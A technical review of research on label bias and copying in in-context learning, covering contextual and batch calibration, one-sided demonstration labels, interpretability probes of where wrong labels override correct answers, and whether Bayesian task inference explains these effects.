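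Removing one demonstration can also change accuracy. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) used the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", with two to four demonstrations of each. Removing one "foo" demonstration lowered accuracy on inputs whose correct label was "foo", with one exception, and removing one "bar" demonstration raised accuracy on those same inputs.

### Contextual calibration

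Zhao and colleagues noticed that these biases usually shift all of a model's answers in the same direction. On one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 answered "positive" far too often, but raising the probability threshold for that answer from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate.

Finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled data. Contextual calibration estimates it without any. The researcher keeps the demonstrations but replaces the test input with a string that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give "positive" and "negative" 50% each. After one two-demonstration prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

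answer = the y in the label space with the largest P(y | demonstrations, x) / P(y | demonstrations, "N/A")

Suppose the model gives a review a 58% probability of being "positive" and 42% of being "negative". Dividing by 61.8% and 38.2% gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the corrected answer is "negative". Contextual calibration keeps the demonstrations in the prompt, so it can remove a preference they created, which Brown and colleagues' correction could not do.

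The gains were often large. With four demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9% on AG News. With eight demonstrations, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 82.0% on film reviews. Later methods replace "N/A" with something closer to the real inputs. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the dataset's texts, and *Batch Calibration* (2023) uses the model's average output over a batch of test inputs.

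All these methods shift every answer to a given prompt by the same amount, so they work only if the model's probabilities still depend on the test input. For example, if a model gives "dog" a probability of 10% for dogs and 2% for cats, a lower cut-off will separate them, but no cut-off will work if it gives 1% for both. Calibration is therefore also a test of whether a model that keeps repeating one label can no longer distinguish between inputs or is only heavily biased toward that label.

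### Eight demonstrations with the same wrong label

Liu tested the most extreme label imbalance. Liu gave six base models, with 0.8 to 8 billion weights each, eight short labeled descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", followed by an unlabeled description of a dog. The labels were balanced in some prompts, and all eight were "cat" in others.

| Model | All eight labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
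|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% ± 27 |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% ± 35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% ± 39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% ± 25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% ± 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% ± 7 |

The collapse also occurred on other tasks. Liu ran three of the models on four tasks, including sentiment and whether something is hot or cold, and all twelve combinations scored below 15% when every label was wrong. When Liu reversed the direction, with eight "dog" labels and a cat to classify, three sizes of Pythia scored 0% and a fourth scored 10%. Five different prompt layouts made no difference to the Pythia models, and Pythia-1B still scored 0% with sixteen demonstrations.

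These scores count only the test inputs whose label is missing from the prompt. A model that always answers "cat" gets 0% on dogs but would get 50% on an even mix of dogs and cats. So the zeros mean the models behaved like pure copiers, not that they did worse than guessing.

The balanced scores are much less certain than the zeros. The ± figures appear to be standard deviations across 10 to 20 random seeds, and Llama-3.2-1B's 51% ± 39 suggests that some orders of the demonstrations gave nearly perfect scores and others gave scores near zero. Pythia-1B's gap between the two kinds of prompt is 56 points in one part of the paper, 64 in another and 80 in a third. Each model was also tested on only 20 to 100 items. Pythia-1B, the Llama models and Qwen3-8B scored between 90% and 100% with no demonstrations, so even balanced demonstrations seem to have made most of them worse.

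It is also unclear what the eight descriptions were, because Liu does not specify whether those labelled "cat" all describe cats. If they do, this is an other-class prompt with correct labels. If some describe dogs, the prompt contains false labels, which gave the models evidence that "cat" might not have its usual meaning.

### Balanced prompts are not neutral either

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, found that balanced prompts often push a model toward one label. Experimenters who use balanced prompts as a baseline for one-sided ones assume that this doesn't happen. The study tested five models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Two were ordinary models that write from left to right, and three were diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes.

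When the demonstrations were eight film reviews with labels alternating between "positive" and "negative", the two ordinary models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, answered "positive" 91% and 88% of the time, although half of the test reviews were negative. Neither majority-label bias nor recency bias can explain the excess of "positive" answers, because the two labels were equally common in the demonstrations and the last label was "negative".

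One possible explanation is that the models continued the pattern, since "positive" comes next in an alternating list that ends with "negative". Consistent with this, Liu found that Pythia models with at least a billion weights scored 72 to 81 points lower when "cat" and "dog" labels strictly alternated than when they were shuffled. But pattern-following can't explain everything, because when the labels were "circle" and "square", all five of Guo and Yuan's models answered "circle" almost every time, in every order tested. Most of the models that gave one answer almost every time already favoured that word without any demonstrations.

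A model that gives the same answer to everything scores about 50% on a balanced two-label test, which looks like ordinary weak performance. Some of Liu's scores with balanced prompts are close to 50%, and because they cover only dogs, a bias towards either word could change them a lot. The gap between one-sided and balanced prompts is real, but we can't conclude much from its exact size.

### The number and position of the labels

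Liu also varied the number of "cat" labels between four and eight. Accuracy on dogs fell as the number rose in all six models. Qwen3-8B got 42% of dogs right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but 0% when all eight labels were "cat". Liu compares this last drop to crossing a threshold.

However, going from seven "cat" labels to eight also removes the last "dog" from the prompt, so the drop may come from the missing label rather than the extra "cat".

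The position of the odd label also makes the curve harder to interpret. A single correct "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed just before the test input, but had no effect at the start of the prompt. If Qwen3-8B behaves the same way, its 42% could be an average of prompts that nearly always produce "dog" and prompts that nearly never do. The curve would then reflect how often the odd label fell near the end.

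Liu suggests ending any prompt with a correctly labelled demonstration that differs from the rest, as a simple defence. The evidence for this is weak, because the 100% accuracy covers only dogs, and a model that copied the last label would also get every dog right. Such a model would also call cats dogs, much as GPT-3 called most reviews negative after three positive demonstrations and a final negative one.

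### Do models treat the labels they see as a complete list?

Liu proposes that a base model treats the words in the label position as the complete list of possible answers. If so, a prompt with eight "cat" labels would make "cat" the only answer on the list. This effect would be stronger than majority-label bias because it would rule out unseen labels altogether.

The main evidence comes from nonsense labels. When every label was "foo", four models put more than 92% of their probability on "foo". Mixing the labels "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb" did not restore the sensible answer, "dog". The models put between 42% and 67% on those five labels together and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu also takes this as evidence against theories in which the model infers the task from the prompt.

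The figure for "dog" is weaker evidence than it seems, because "dog" had almost no probability to begin with. In a related experiment with four animals and no demonstrations, the three models tested gave the correct label a probability of at most 0.2%, since many other words can follow a description of an animal. Yet Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B ranked the correct animal above the other three 80% and 95% of the time, respectively. We would therefore need to know whether "dog" was still more probable than "cat" after the nonsense labels, but Liu reports only the probability of "dog". The models also put between 33% and 58% of their probability on words outside the five nonsense labels, so those labels were not the only possible outputs.

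The experiment with four animals is a better test because it uses real labels. The permitted answers were "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish", and each prompt had eight demonstrations. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to "dog" when the test input described a dog.

| Labels in the prompt | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
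| All four animals, balanced | 32.7% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| Only "cat" | 4.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Only "bird" | 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| "Cat", "bird" and "fish" | 3.5% | 34.5% | 40.9% |

With balanced labels, the models were right 78% to 92% of the time. When every demonstration was labeled "cat", or every one was labeled "bird", all three models scored 0%. When the demonstrations included "cat", "bird" and "fish" but not "dog", Pythia-1B scored 1%, while Llama-3.2-1B scored 44% and Qwen3-8B scored 46%. Guessing among the four animals would give 25%.

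That result contradicts the idea of an exhaustive list, at least for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B. Demonstrations that never mentioned "dog" raised its probability from 0.2% to 34.5% in one model and from 0.1% to 40.9% in the other. Most likely, three different animal names lead the model to answer with an animal, which can be one that isn't in the prompt. Leaving out "dog" still lowered its probability by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4 compared with balanced labels, but only Pythia-1B gave it a probability near zero.

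On a two-label task, leaving one label out means that all the demonstrations share the other. The table helps to separate the effects of the missing label and the uniform labels. "Dog" is missing from each of the last three prompts, yet Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B fail completely only when the demonstrations all have the same label, so uniform labels do more damage to these models' performance than a missing label does. Long and colleagues' topic data fit this pattern, since their models usually performed well on AG News when the demonstrations were drawn at random from other classes and the wrong labels were mixed.

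Models can copy the form of a label as well as its content. Liu used "very positive" and "very negative" as labels for sentiment. Without demonstrations, the models almost never began an answer with "very", but with demonstrations they gave it a probability of 74% to 98%. After eight "very positive" demonstrations, they gave "positive" a probability of 80% to 86% as the word following "very", compared with 5% to 17% after eight "very negative" ones. When the label was just "positive", the probability of "very" stayed near zero, so the models were copying the whole two-word pattern.

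### What calibration restores

If the models had only developed a strong bias towards "cat", contextual calibration should restore much of the lost accuracy. Liu tested it on Pythia-1B with three tasks. Calibration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on arithmetic and from 0% to 60% on cats and dogs, but accuracy on a negation task stayed at 0%.

On cats and dogs, calibration brought Pythia-1B back to about where it would have been without the one-sided prompt, since the model averaged only 56% with balanced labels. Liu describes the 40 points still missing as a residual that calibration cannot remove, but that figure is the gap to a perfect score. Of the three results, only the negation result shows a collapse that calibration cannot correct.

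Even that failure might come from the choice of "N/A" as the empty input. Among Guo and Yuan's balanced two-label prompts with eight demonstrations, answers collapsed onto one word in 45 combinations of model and label pair. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them, including 10 of the 19 from the two ordinary left-to-right models. Batch calibration rebalanced the two answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. So in most of these cases, the model's probabilities still distinguished the inputs even though its answers did not.

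The difference was greater with four labels, where contextual calibration repaired 49 of 894 collapsed cases and batch calibration repaired 824. These collapses happened with balanced demonstrations, so they may not have the same cause as Liu's. Even so, a failed correction with "N/A" is poor evidence that a model has stopped reading the test input. Batch calibration is hard to use routinely because it needs a whole batch of test inputs before it can correct any of them.

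### "Encode-then-override"

Liu looked inside the models to find where the wrong label takes over. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and Pythia-1B has 16. A part of each layer called attention brings in information from earlier in the prompt.

The method was activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another. Liu gave Pythia-1B the same description of a dog after balanced labels and after eight "cat" labels. The patch copied the attention output at the last position from the balanced run into the "cat" run, at layers 7, 10 and 11. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the balanced run. The share of the gap that a patch closes is:

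recovery = (P_patched − P_one-sided) / (P_balanced − P_one-sided)

These averages give a recovery of 97%, while Liu reports 98.4%, with a 95% interval from 84% to 112%. Across all 560 possible sets of three layers, the average recovery was 18%, and only one set recovered more than the chosen one. Attention in each layer of Pythia-1B is split into eight units called heads, and patching 4 of the model's 128 heads closed 87.6% of the gap. In Llama-3.2-1B the effect was more spread out, and it took five layers to recover 89%.

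These numbers show clearly where the model makes the decision, but not how. The patched states come from a run in which the model already favoured "dog", so they may just contain that answer. When Liu switched off the heads that pushed most strongly towards "cat", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and the model also did worse on the balanced prompts. Those heads seem to promote labels in general, rather than wrong labels specifically.

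Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B. This method turns the state at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if it were the final layer. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" was more probable than "cat" for nearly 100% of the dog descriptions, whether the demonstration labels were balanced or all "cat". By layer 14, the figure had fallen to 0% when the labels were all "cat". Liu concludes that the model first encodes the correct answer and then overrides it with the label from the prompt.

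This reading is plausible, but two details weaken it. Accuracy also fell, to 49%, in the balanced prompts, so the later layers discard many correct answers even when the demonstrations don't favour "cat". Accuracy was also again measured only on dogs. If the middle layers favour the word "dog" for any animal, they would score 100% without distinguishing dogs from other animals. Running the lens on descriptions of cats after the same prompts would show whether they do.

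### Why instruction-tuned models did not fall to zero

The four instruction-tuned models that Long and colleagues tested averaged between 37% and 70% with demonstrations from other classes. Several differences between the experiments could explain why Liu's models did much worse.

Scoring is one of them, since Liu compares label probabilities and Long and colleagues score what the model writes. But scoring can't explain most of the difference. ChatGPT wrote the correct label for most film reviews after five random demonstrations that all had the opposite label, and comparing probabilities would be very unlikely to turn all of those answers into errors.

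Whether the prompt includes an instruction probably matters more. Long and colleagues' prompts named the task, if only briefly. Liu's example prompts contain only descriptions and labels, so it makes sense for a base model to predict "cat" again when "cat" has followed every description. Mishra and colleagues' label swaps also support this, since category definitions made models follow the demonstrated labels less. Nobody seems to have added an instruction to Liu's prompts while keeping everything else fixed.

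Instruction tuning alone did not remove the effect of one-sided labels. When Liu gave two instruction-tuned models the same bare prompts as the base models, the gap between balanced and one-sided labels was still 52 to 87 points. The gap shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the prompt used the model's chat template, which marks the user's request and the start of the reply. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat template reversed the effect, and the model did better with eight wrong labels than with balanced ones. GPT-3.5 Instruct had also done better with other-class demonstrations than with same-class ones. Llama and Qwen reacted too differently to support a general rule about chat templates.

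### Larger models

Five of the six models scored 0% or 1% with one-sided labels, so the gap between a model's balanced and one-sided scores mostly reflects how well it did with balanced labels. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, has the largest gap, but that doesn't support Liu's conclusion that bigger models fixate more strongly. The only scores clearly above zero with one-sided labels came from Llama-3.2-3B, the larger of the two Llama models, and, in the reversed test, from Pythia-6.9B, the largest Pythia. These are faint hints that size helps, but the item sets are too small to conclude more.

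Evidence from bigger models is indirect. GPT-3 with 175 billion weights performed well when a label was missing, but with one demonstration rather than eight. The results of Xu and colleagues for commercial image models are inconclusive, because the usual pattern did not hold in two cases where every example was positive. Liu leaves base models with 70 billion weights or more to future work. For the far larger models now in use, it is unknown whether eight identical wrong labels would still reduce accuracy to zero, or whether a chat template and a clear instruction would prevent it.

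## Would a model that inferred the task answer these prompts differently?

A model that calls a dog "cat" after eight demonstrations labelled "cat" looks like a copier. But the prompt also gives it some reason to think that "cat" is the expected answer to everything. Same-class and other-class tests on two-label tasks have the same problem, because every demonstration in them carries one label. The argument has three steps:

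1. The tests count a wrong answer as copying if it matches the demonstrated label.
2. A prompt with only one label is evidence for the task "always give this label", as well as for the task the experimenter had in mind.
3. A model that infers its task from the demonstrations might therefore settle on "always give this label" and answer exactly as a copier would.

The first step is true by design. The argument's strength depends on the second step, because weak evidence for the constant-label task would rarely change an answer.

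### In-context learning as inference about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a theory that lets us calculate the strength of that evidence. The theory starts from the fact that the sentences of a document are usually related. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts text well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. The model uses the same skill when it continues the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

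Xie and colleagues call the hidden variable a concept. If we treat each concept as a task, the theory gives the probability of an answer as:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over every task to which the model assigns nonzero probability. The last term is the posterior, the probability of a task given the prompt. It depends on how well the task predicts the prompt and on the prior, the task's probability before the prompt.

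"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proves that, with enough demonstrations, the most probable answer becomes the best answer for the intended task. The proof assumes that the prior over tasks includes the intended one, that the demonstrations distinguish it well enough from the others, and that the training documents are artificial and have a simple statistical structure. Small models trained on such documents did learn in context.

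A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the theory to explain why random labels did little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments. The inputs, the label words, the format and the pairing of inputs with labels are all evidence about the task, and random labels remove only the pairing.

### How quickly identical labels add up

Let ε be the prior probability of the task "always give this label", and suppose the intended task has K equally common classes. For now, assume that the reader of the prompt looks only at the labels. The intended task would produce n copies of this label with probability (1/K)ⁿ, while the constant-label task would produce them with certainty. Bayes' rule then gives:

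p(constant-label task | n identical labels) = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)(1/K)ⁿ)

With a prior of 0.001, two classes and five labels, this is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/32), or about 3%. The table shows how the result changes with the prior.

| Prior | 5 labels, two classes | 8 labels, two classes | 16 labels, two classes | 5 labels, four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 87% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 20% | 98% | 51% |
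| 0.01 | 24% | 72% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 97% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Nobody has measured this prior in a real model, and the answer depends heavily on it. A reader who is certain that the test input is a dog will answer "cat" only if the constant-label task is more likely than not. With two classes, that requires a prior above 3% after five demonstrations, but only above 0.4% after eight. A less certain reader will answer "cat" at a lower posterior. For example, if the reader thinks the input is a dog with 60% probability and the constant-label task has a posterior of 20%, the probability of "cat" is 20% + 80% × 40% = 52%.

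So the objection is weaker against Long and colleagues' five-demonstration tests than against Liu's eight-demonstration tests. Long and colleagues' prompts, unlike Liu's, also named the task, which should lower the prior probability of the rule "always give this label".

AG News has four topics. If an other-class prompt contains two different labels, it rules out a strict constant-label task, in which every story gets the same label. But if five retrieved stories all share one wrong label, the constant-label task is about as likely as the intended one, even if its prior probability is only 0.001.

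### What the inputs add

A reader who also looks at the inputs can reach a very different result. Suppose the prompt has five glowing reviews, all labelled "positive". The tasks "label the sentiment" and "always answer positive" both predict those labels perfectly, so the reviews don't favor either one. The probability of the constant-label task stays at its prior of 0.1%, however many such reviews the prompt contains.

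False labels, by contrast, make the constant-label task more probable, and Liu's prompts may have included some. If four of the eight "cat" descriptions were of dogs, a reader who allowed a 5% chance of error in each label would give the constant-label task a posterior probability of 99.5% instead of 20%. The objection is therefore strong when the labels are false or when the model cannot classify the demonstrations by itself, and weak when the labels are correct and the texts are easy, as in SST-2.

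Correct labels can still support a more modest conclusion, that positive reviews are common in this collection. Statisticians estimate such a share in the same way as the bias of a coin. If every share is equally likely at the start, the chance that the next review is positive is:

(1 + number of positive reviews so far) / (2 + number of reviews so far)

After five positive reviews, the probability that the next one is positive is 6/7, so the odds are six to one in favour of "positive" before the reader has seen the test review. A clearly hostile review easily outweighs those odds, but if a mixed review's wording favours "negative" by only four to one, "positive" still has a probability of 60%. A careful reader would therefore agree with a model that copies the majority label on some of the harder inputs, and would score lower when the demonstrations all come from the opposite class to the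 test review than when they come from the same class.

### Do models update their beliefs this way?

Coin flips are a good test because the correct probabilities are known. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires. Their deviations came mainly from a poor prior rather than a faulty update.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (*BayesBench*, 2026) found larger errors. They showed seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, the results of up to 100 flips of a biased coin and compared each prediction with the formula above. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models' often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. A model that overreacts would treat a run of identical labels as stronger evidence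 than it is.

The objection doesn't depend on models being good Bayesian reasoners. If a model that copies labels and an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give the same answer to a prompt, we can't use that answer to determine which of them the tested model resembles.

### Choosing demonstrations by the answer

In an ordinary few-shot test with random demonstrations, the labels in the prompt reveal nothing about the test input's label, but they do reveal something when the experimenter chooses demonstrations by that input's gold label. In a same-class prompt, every demonstration has the correct label. In an other-class prompt for a two-label task, every demonstration has the wrong label, so the correct label is the one that doesn't appear.

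Elimination can work with more labels too. On AG News, five random stories from the three wrong topics will include all three about 62% of the time, leaving only the correct topic missing. A model that can identify the four possible topics and tends to output one missing from the examples would therefore gain accuracy without classifying anything.

This selection also misleads a model that reasons well. Inferring a task or a base rate from demonstrations makes sense if they were chosen without regard to the test input. In the other-class condition, the experimenter chose them to suggest a wrong answer, so a low score may come from sound reasoning about a misleading sample.

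### A label the model has never seen

In Long and colleagues' two-label other-class tests, models that were unsure of the missing label word often gave unusable answers. If the experimenter compares label probabilities instead, the same uncertainty can look like copying.

Suppose every demonstration in a prompt is labelled "cat", and the final input describes a dog. The model assigns 30% probability to "cat", 25% to "dog", and the remaining 45% to "puppy", "hound" and similar words. An experimenter who compares only P(dog) with P(cat) would record an error in favour of the demonstrated label, even though the model assigned 70% of the probability to words other than "cat".

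Spreading the correct answer's probability over many synonyms cannot explain all of Liu's results. In the experiment with four animals, the models put between 83% and 98% of their probability on the single label they had seen.

### Does fixation contradict Bayesian inference?

Liu accepts that, under Xie and colleagues' theory, identical labels are strong evidence for a constant-label task, and suggests that Qwen3-8B's sudden drop at the eighth "cat" label could be the point where the posterior crosses a threshold.

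Earlier work makes such a jump plausible. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 models sequences of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern. As the sequences grew longer, the models switched abruptly from random-looking continuations to repeating the pattern. A model that averages over all possible tasks should change more gradually, but one that acts only on the most probable task will switch suddenly when another task becomes more probable.

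Liu nevertheless argues that fixation is incompatible with Bayesian accounts, for two other reasons.

The first is the experiment with varied nonsense labels, in which the model gave "dog" almost no probability. Liu reasons that words such as "foo" and "vex" fit no coherent concept, so a Bayesian reader should treat them as uninformative and return to "dog".

This assumes the prior contains no tasks with arbitrary labels. Training text contains many codes, abbreviations and placeholder names, so the prior probably includes some. The Stanford AI Lab post also suggests models could handle unfamiliar tasks by combining general operations such as copying and swapping. It describes a test in which GPT-3 learned from examples to answer with an animal for each sport and a sport for each vegetable.

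Once the prior allows arbitrary labels, eight nonsense words are strong evidence that the task uses them. Suppose each label in an animal-naming task has a 1% chance of being a word other than the animal's name. The chance of eight such labels in a row is then 1 in 10¹⁶. A task with arbitrary code words could start with a prior of one in a billion and still end up about ten million times more likely than naming the animal. An ideal reader would therefore expect another code word and consider "dog" very unlikely.

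Liu's second reason is that the correct answer is readable in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B and disappears later. Liu claims that no Bayesian process would compute the correct answer and then discard it, whatever its prior. However, Xie and colleagues' formula includes a separate answer for every task, so a model that follows it has to compute even the answers that will receive little weight. For example, "dog" is the right answer if the task is to name the animal, but the final answer should still be "cat" if the constant-label task ends up with most of the weight.

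*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) mixed examples of several tasks in one prompt, with 20 examples of each. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B typically gave substantial probability to the answers of at least two of the tasks. Xiong and colleagues also proved that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can carry out several tasks at once with seven layers and weight their answers according to the examples in the prompt.

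In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found something similar in small networks trained on tasks such as predicting rolls of biased dice. Intermediate states were mixtures of one component per task, with weights that followed the Bayesian posterior. Later layers can turn such a mixture into a prediction, so an intermediate state need not match the final answer. The networks handled tasks outside their training differently, so this result is about recognising familiar tasks.

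A task may also require a model to reverse an answer it has already computed. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Llama-2-70b-chat to answer true-or-false questions falsely, and with the most effective prompts it was right less than 5% of the time. They also trained simple classifiers to predict whether a statement was true from the model's internal states when it was told to be honest. When the model was told to lie, many of these classifiers still worked in the early and middle layers, but after about layer 23 their predictions were often reversed. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimated the truth and then negated it. Since the model was told to answer falsely, finding the correct answer in its middle layers does not show that its false final answer was a failure of inference.

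These replies show only that Liu's two arguments don't rule out Bayesian inference. A model that simply retrieves words from the label position could produce the same results.

### The order of the demonstrations

Liu's findings provide a better argument against Bayesian inference. A single correct "dog" demonstration reversed the answers about dogs when it came after the seven "cat" ones, but didn't change them when it came before. Both prompts contain the same demonstrations, so if their order carries no information, an ideal Bayesian reader must give the same answer to both, whatever its prior.

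Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, based a more general test on this requirement. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian model's predictions should not change on average after it generates more data points itself, because those points contain no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this condition in some settings, especially when they generated long sequences. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

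In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference but argue that a model can still come close to it. After 256 random binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were only 0.02 bits per symbol worse than the ideal ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, reordering the demonstrations typically changed the probability of the correct answer by only 1.6 percentage points.

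Chlon and colleagues' defence does not extend easily to Liu's prompts. They prove that a model whose predictions are close to Bayesian on average cannot change them greatly whenever the order changes. A swing from 0% to 100% accuracy is much larger than anything they report for MMLU, although a small change in probability can cause a large change in accuracy when two labels are almost equally likely.

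A defender of the Bayesian account could say that order matters in real text. A list may change subject partway through, and a new label at the end is better evidence of a recent change than one at the start. Xie and colleagues' own small models were also sensitive to the order of examples. But if the prior can include any dependence on order, it can fit almost any result, and the theory then predicts very little about copying.

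### Comparisons that avoid the constant-label problem

The simplest remedy is to use both labels equally often in every prompt and vary something else, such as which inputs carry which labels or whether the demonstration most similar to the test input has the right label. Neither a constant-label task nor an inferred base rate can then explain why the model answers two such prompts differently. Each prompt also shows the model how to write both answers.

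Liu's experiment with four animals comes close to this. The models were right 78% to 92% of the time with balanced, correct labels and 45% to 73% of the time with random ones. Both kinds of prompt usually contain several animal names, so a task of giving every description the same label cannot explain the difference. But random assignment also changes how often each name appears. Shuffling the same eight labels among the same eight descriptions would keep those counts the same.

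The labels should also be in an irregular order. If two labels are equally likely in every position, any particular sequence of eight has a probability of 1 in 256, so strict alternation is as strong evidence for "alternate the labels" as eight identical labels are for "always give this label". Using several irregular orders avoids giving the model such evidence. If each label comes last in equally many of them, a preference for the final label won't favour one answer.

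## Does the model copy the label of the most similar demonstration?

Even when a prompt has equal numbers of each label, the model may copy the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the test input. Changing that demonstration's label hardly affects the label counts, so if the model's answer changes too, the model is probably not just copying the majority label.

### The copying effect

Lyu and colleagues tested this in 2022 on GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters. They chose demonstrations either at random or for their similarity to the test input, and labeled them either correctly or at random.

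When the demonstrations were chosen at random, it hardly mattered whether their labels were correct, as Min and colleagues had found. On CR, a set of product reviews, GPT-J scored 84.4% with correct labels and 82.3% with random ones. When the demonstrations were similar to the test input, random labels lowered accuracy much more. But this doesn't prove that the model was copying, since false labels on relevant examples would also mislead a model that was learning the task from them.

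They then put an exact copy of the test input among the demonstrations, with either the correct or the wrong label. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the label on the copy. GPT-NeoX is a similar model with 20 billion weights.

| Label on the copy | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The first row is weak evidence of copying. GPT-J labels about 84% of these reviews correctly with ordinary demonstrations, so it would match a correct label about 84% of the time even if the copy had no effect. The second row is much stronger evidence, because if the copy had no effect, GPT-J would match a wrong label only when it misclassified the review, or about 16% of the time. It matched the wrong label 73.9% of the time.

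The two rows together give an estimate of how often the models copied. If a model copies on a share c of the inputs and is right on a share a of the rest, then:

match with a correct label = c + (1 − c)a

match with a wrong label = c + (1 − c)(1 − a)

The sum is 1 + c, so c is about 65% for GPT-J and 76% for GPT-NeoX. As before, this assumes that the model is equally accurate under both prompts when it doesn't copy.

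The scoring method may have inflated these figures. Lyu and colleagues used channel inference, which compares the probabilities of the review after each label, whereas the usual method compares the probabilities of the labels after the review. The prompt already contains the whole review after one of the labels, so the model can favour that label by repeating the text. They don't report identical-example figures for the usual method.

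### Two ways to reduce copying

Lyu and colleagues wanted to avoid copying because their method, Z-ICL, gives its demonstrations random labels, so a copied label is right only by chance. Z-ICL needs no labelled data because it finds sentences similar to the test input in a large collection of ordinary text and assigns the labels at random. The resulting prompt shows the model the kind of text and the possible labels.

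In the simplest version, which used the most similar sentences as demonstrations and the real label words, GPT-J scored 62.1% on CR, worse than the 73.2% it scored with no demonstrations.

The first remedy is to replace the most similar sentence in the prompt with its "physical neighbour", the sentence next to it in the original document. This sentence is likely to have a similar subject and style, but it resembles the test input less closely.

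The second is synonym labelling, where the demonstrations use "good" and "bad" but the model has to choose between "great" and "terrible". It can't answer by repeating a word from the prompt, though it could still copy the meaning of a label.

With both changes, GPT-J's score on CR rose to 80.1%. Even unrelated words worked better than the real labels in the demonstrations, which suggests that repeating the exact word was part of the problem. Synonyms worked better still, so the meaning of the labels also helped. The effect of physical neighbours is harder to interpret, because they change the content of the demonstrations as well as their similarity to the test input.

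Lyu and colleagues also switched off the attention heads that seemed most responsible for copying. Accuracy improved for every retrieval method, and it improved most when the prompt contained the nearest sentences.

### When one copy is not enough

Kossen and colleagues ran a similar test and reached a different conclusion. They used film reviews from SST-2, ten demonstrations and several Llama and Falcon models. The prompt contained the test input zero, one or four times. Some prompts used the labels with their usual meaning, while others swapped them or replaced them with arbitrary ones.

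A single copy improved accuracy when the labels were swapped or arbitrary, but never made it perfect. With four copies, accuracy was perfect under all three kinds of labels, with almost no variation between models. Kossen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not a nearest-neighbour predictor, which would always return the label of the closest example. They consider this sensible, since any single example could be mislabelled.

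The two results conflict less than they seem. Lyu and colleagues call it copying when a model follows the label in most cases, whereas Kossen and colleagues looked for a model that always does. By that stricter standard, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX would not count as copying either, since they ignored the wrong label 26% and 18% of the time.

The prompts also differ in which answer the other demonstrations support. When Kossen and colleagues swapped the labels, they swapped all of them, so the label on the exact copy agreed with the rest of the prompt. This is a poor test for separating copying from learning the swapped rule, because both lead to the same answer. But it strengthens the evidence against automatic copying, because the model did not always give the copy's label even when the other demonstrations supported it.

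Four copies also change the label counts. If the other six demonstrations are evenly split, seven of the ten have the same label as the copies. Copying the majority label could therefore explain some of the improvement, but not perfect accuracy on its own.

### Voting without the model

Researchers can also find out how much copying could achieve by taking a vote among the retrieved labels without running the language model. Mishra and colleagues found that such a vote achieved most of the gain from retrieval on two of their three sets of political texts.

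But a second experiment in the same study shows that label counts can't be the whole explanation. Mishra and colleagues retrieved the two most similar texts from each category, rather than the most similar texts overall, so a plain vote over the examples' labels would always be a tie.

| Mistral's score (1 is perfect) | Manifesto sentences | Violence reports |
|---|---|---|
| Category definitions only | 0.404 | 0.548 |
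| With the two nearest texts per category | 0.513 | 0.719 |
| With the nearest texts overall | 0.551 | 0.774 |

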